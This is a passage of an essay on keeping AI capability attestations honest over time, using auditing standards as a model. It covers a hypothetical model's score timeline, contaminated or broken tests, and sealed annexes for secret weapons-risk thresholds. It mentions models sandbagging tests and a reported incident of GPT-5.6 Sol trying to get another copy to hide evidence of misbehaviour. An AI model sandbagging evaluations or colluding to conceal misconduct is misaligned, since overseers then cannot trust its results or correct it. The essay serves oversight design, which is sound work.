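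The developer releases the weights on August 10, which immediately voids the attestation for downloaded copies. The evaluator had used the notice period to test fine-tuning, browsing and the July method together, and reached a score of 71.

| Date | Event | Version | Highest score | Margin | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | First test ends | Original | 45 | 25 | Valid to September 1 |
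| April 10 | New checkpoint | Without browsing | 49 | 21 | Valid to August 22 |
| June 3 | Re-test with browsing | With browsing | 55 | 15 | Valid to August 3 |
| June 26 | Test of fine-tuning | Customers' versions | 63 | 7 | Excluded |
| July 6 | Outside paper | Without browsing | 64 (assumed) | 6 | Suspended |
| July 6 | Outside paper | With browsing | 70 (assumed) | 0 | Suspended |
| July 20 | Re-test with the new method | Without browsing | 53 | 17 | Valid to August 22 |
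| July 20 | Re-test with the new method | With browsing | 61 | 9 | Suspended |
| August 10 | Weight release | Downloaded copies | 71 | −1 | Void |

From August 10 to August 22, the attestation is still valid for the hosted model without browsing, but not for what people can do with downloaded copies. Customers of the fine-tuning service may also be able to reach 71, so the evaluator should have told the developer and any responsible government body as soon as it had that result.

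Adding the full 15 points is deliberately harsh, and a rival could exploit this by publishing an inflated result to get Alder suspended. The evaluator can reduce this risk by counting only methods that come with working code and that it has reproduced on at least one model. Reproducing a method should take only days.

### Facts that come to light after signing

If the method in the July paper was instead already public in January, the March attestation was wrong from the start. Financial auditors have long had rules for this situation.

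XRB's *ISA (NZ) 560*, New Zealand's version of the international standard, distinguishes events between the date of the accounts and the date of the auditor's report from facts the auditor learns after the report. For Alder, the first group would be anything that happened between the end of testing on March 1 and the day the evaluator signed. The evaluator should ask about changes during that period before signing.

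The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, covers the second group. Under PCAOB's *AS 2905*, auditors need not keep investigating after the date of the report. But if they receive new information that they would have looked into during the audit, they must find out whether it is reliable and whether the facts existed when they reported. They act if both are true and two further conditions hold:

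1. The facts would have affected the report.
2. People are relying on the accounts, or are likely to, and would consider the facts important.

The auditor then advises the client to tell those people. If the client can quickly work out the effect, it issues corrected accounts with a new auditor's report. If that would take a long investigation and a correction looks likely, the client tells people not to rely on the old accounts in the meantime. If the client refuses, the auditor notifies every board member. The auditor then tells the client to stop associating the report with the accounts, and warns regulators and anyone it knows is relying on the accounts.

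Evaluators could adopt most of this, but they should not adopt the rule that nobody has to keep looking for new information after the report is issued. PCAOB's *AT Section 101 paragraph 99* also applied that rule to attestation reports until the end of 2016. Accounts describe a past year, but people use an attestation to judge what a model can do now, so somebody has to watch for new methods. Evaluators would also need the right to warn people without the company's consent, so Alder's last clause includes it. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information.

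The auditors' conditions give different answers for different faults in a test.

Suppose the evaluator learns that the test was contaminated because 100 of its 400 questions were in Alder's training data. Training on those questions would normally raise the score, but Alder still scored no more than 45. The verdict would have been the same without the contamination, so the evaluator corrects the description of the test and leaves the attestation in force. It must replace those questions before any re-test, because a later rise in the score could be due to memorization. If the developer had deliberately trained the model to get them wrong, a statement in Schedule A would be false and the attestation would be void.

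**Broken tests.** Suppose that on April 1 the evaluator finds that the scoring software rejected every answer to 40 questions. Without those questions, Alder's score is 164 out of 360, or 46 percent, and the upper limit rises from 45 to 50 percent. The claim is still true, but the 20-point margin is only enough for the attestation to last four months. The evaluator publishes a correction and moves the end date to July 1. If it had found the fault in August, it would also have had to warn everyone who had relied on the attestation in July.

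METR dealt with a similar problem in its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Excluding seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, which METR judged too small a change to affect its conclusions. An evaluator should look for faults in successful runs as well as failed ones. METR had checked only the failed runs, and warned that this biased its correction.

If a model fails on purpose, the evaluator can't correct the score by removing a few questions, because any of the wrong answers might have been deliberate. PCAOB's *AS 2901*, which takes effect on December 15, 2026, is a better parallel. It applies when auditors gathered too little evidence to support their opinion, even if nobody has shown that the opinion was wrong. They must either get the missing evidence or act to prevent further reliance on the report.

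For Alder, the evaluator would suspend the attestation for every version on the day it found credible signs that the model had failed a test on purpose. It would then try to recover the hidden ability, for instance by fine-tuning the model on the task, and withdraw the attestation if it still could not set an upper limit on that ability. The developer may supply such signs. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR about GPT-5.6 Sol included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehavior. This is a good reason to include incident reports in the developer's monthly duties, though it is not evidence that the model failed a test on purpose.

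AS 2901 applies unless it is probable that nobody is relying on the report. A company's use of the report in its latest official filing normally counts as evidence that people are relying on it. Similarly, if Alder's developer still links to the attestation from its product page, the evaluator should assume that people rely on it.

### Triggers for a secret test

An auditor who withdraws a report should describe the new facts as precisely as possible, but an evaluator of weapons knowledge often can't because the details could help attackers. A trigger such as "suspend if the model scores 70 on growing this pathogen" would reveal both the threshold and the task. Stating the reason for a suspension can be just as harmful. If the register announced that Alder had come close to the threshold when it used browsing and the July method, attackers would know what to try.

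Even if the evaluator gives no reasons for its suspensions, readers can use their pattern to estimate the amount in the annex. Suppose a paper in June reported a gain of 4 points and the evaluator did nothing, then suspended Alder after a later paper reported a gain of 15. Readers could infer that the amount was at least 4 points and less than 15. If they also knew about the 10-point reserve, they could infer that each version's margin had been at least 14 points and less than 25. Each new paper could narrow the range further.

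One remedy is to use public proxy measures, with the same limits for every model:

> When a published method raises scores by five points or more on a benchmark in Schedule C, we suspend every attestation we have signed.

Anyone can check this trigger, and a suspension reveals nothing about Alder in particular. But public benchmarks are only loosely related to dangerous skills, so the rule will miss some gains in those skills and cause needless re-tests. A developer can also avoid improving the listed scores. People may be able to guess the subject of the secret test from the choice of benchmarks, unless the evaluator uses the same broad list for every attestation.

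A sealed annex can hold the real threshold, scores and triggers. The evaluator deposits it with a regulator or a second evaluator and publishes its hash, so that nobody can quietly change the threshold later. The annex must include a long random string. If it held only a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone could hash all 101 possibilities to find the match. But relying parties must trust the holder, and a leak would expose everything at once. The holder could at least countersign a public statement modeled on METR's declaration in its Frontier Risk Report that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

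The evaluator could also let attestations expire on fixed dates and never explain why it has not renewed one. This hides the reason only if harmless lapses are common. Suppose 2 percent of attestations lapse because the model has come too close to the threshold, and 8 percent because the developer has retired the model or stopped paying for tests. A reader who sees a lapse can infer a 20 percent chance of a dangerous result. If harmless lapses rose to 38 percent, that chance would fall to 5 percent, but customers would find the scheme less useful. Routine expiry is also slow. If the evaluator discovered a danger two months into a six-month attestation and waited for the end date, people would rely on a false claim for four more months.

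These methods work better together. Public events such as a new checkpoint or a weight release can suspend or void an attestation automatically, whatever a test would show. The notice for Alder's downloaded copies therefore needs to mention only the release, and the score of 71 stays secret. The numerical triggers belong in the annex. When a re-test goes badly, the full result should go to the developer's board and the responsible government body, in line with the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* to give boards, executives and sometimes regulators the unredacted report. The public notice can be brief:

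> This attestation no longer covers Alder with browsing. We never give reasons for a lapse.

In July, that notice would still have revealed too much. The evaluator reinstated only the version without browsing, so readers could have guessed that browsing made the difference. The evaluator could have avoided this by keeping both versions suspended until both attestations had expired. Customers who kept browsing off would then have lost about a month of valid coverage, from July 20 to August 22, which is probably acceptable for a claim about weapons.
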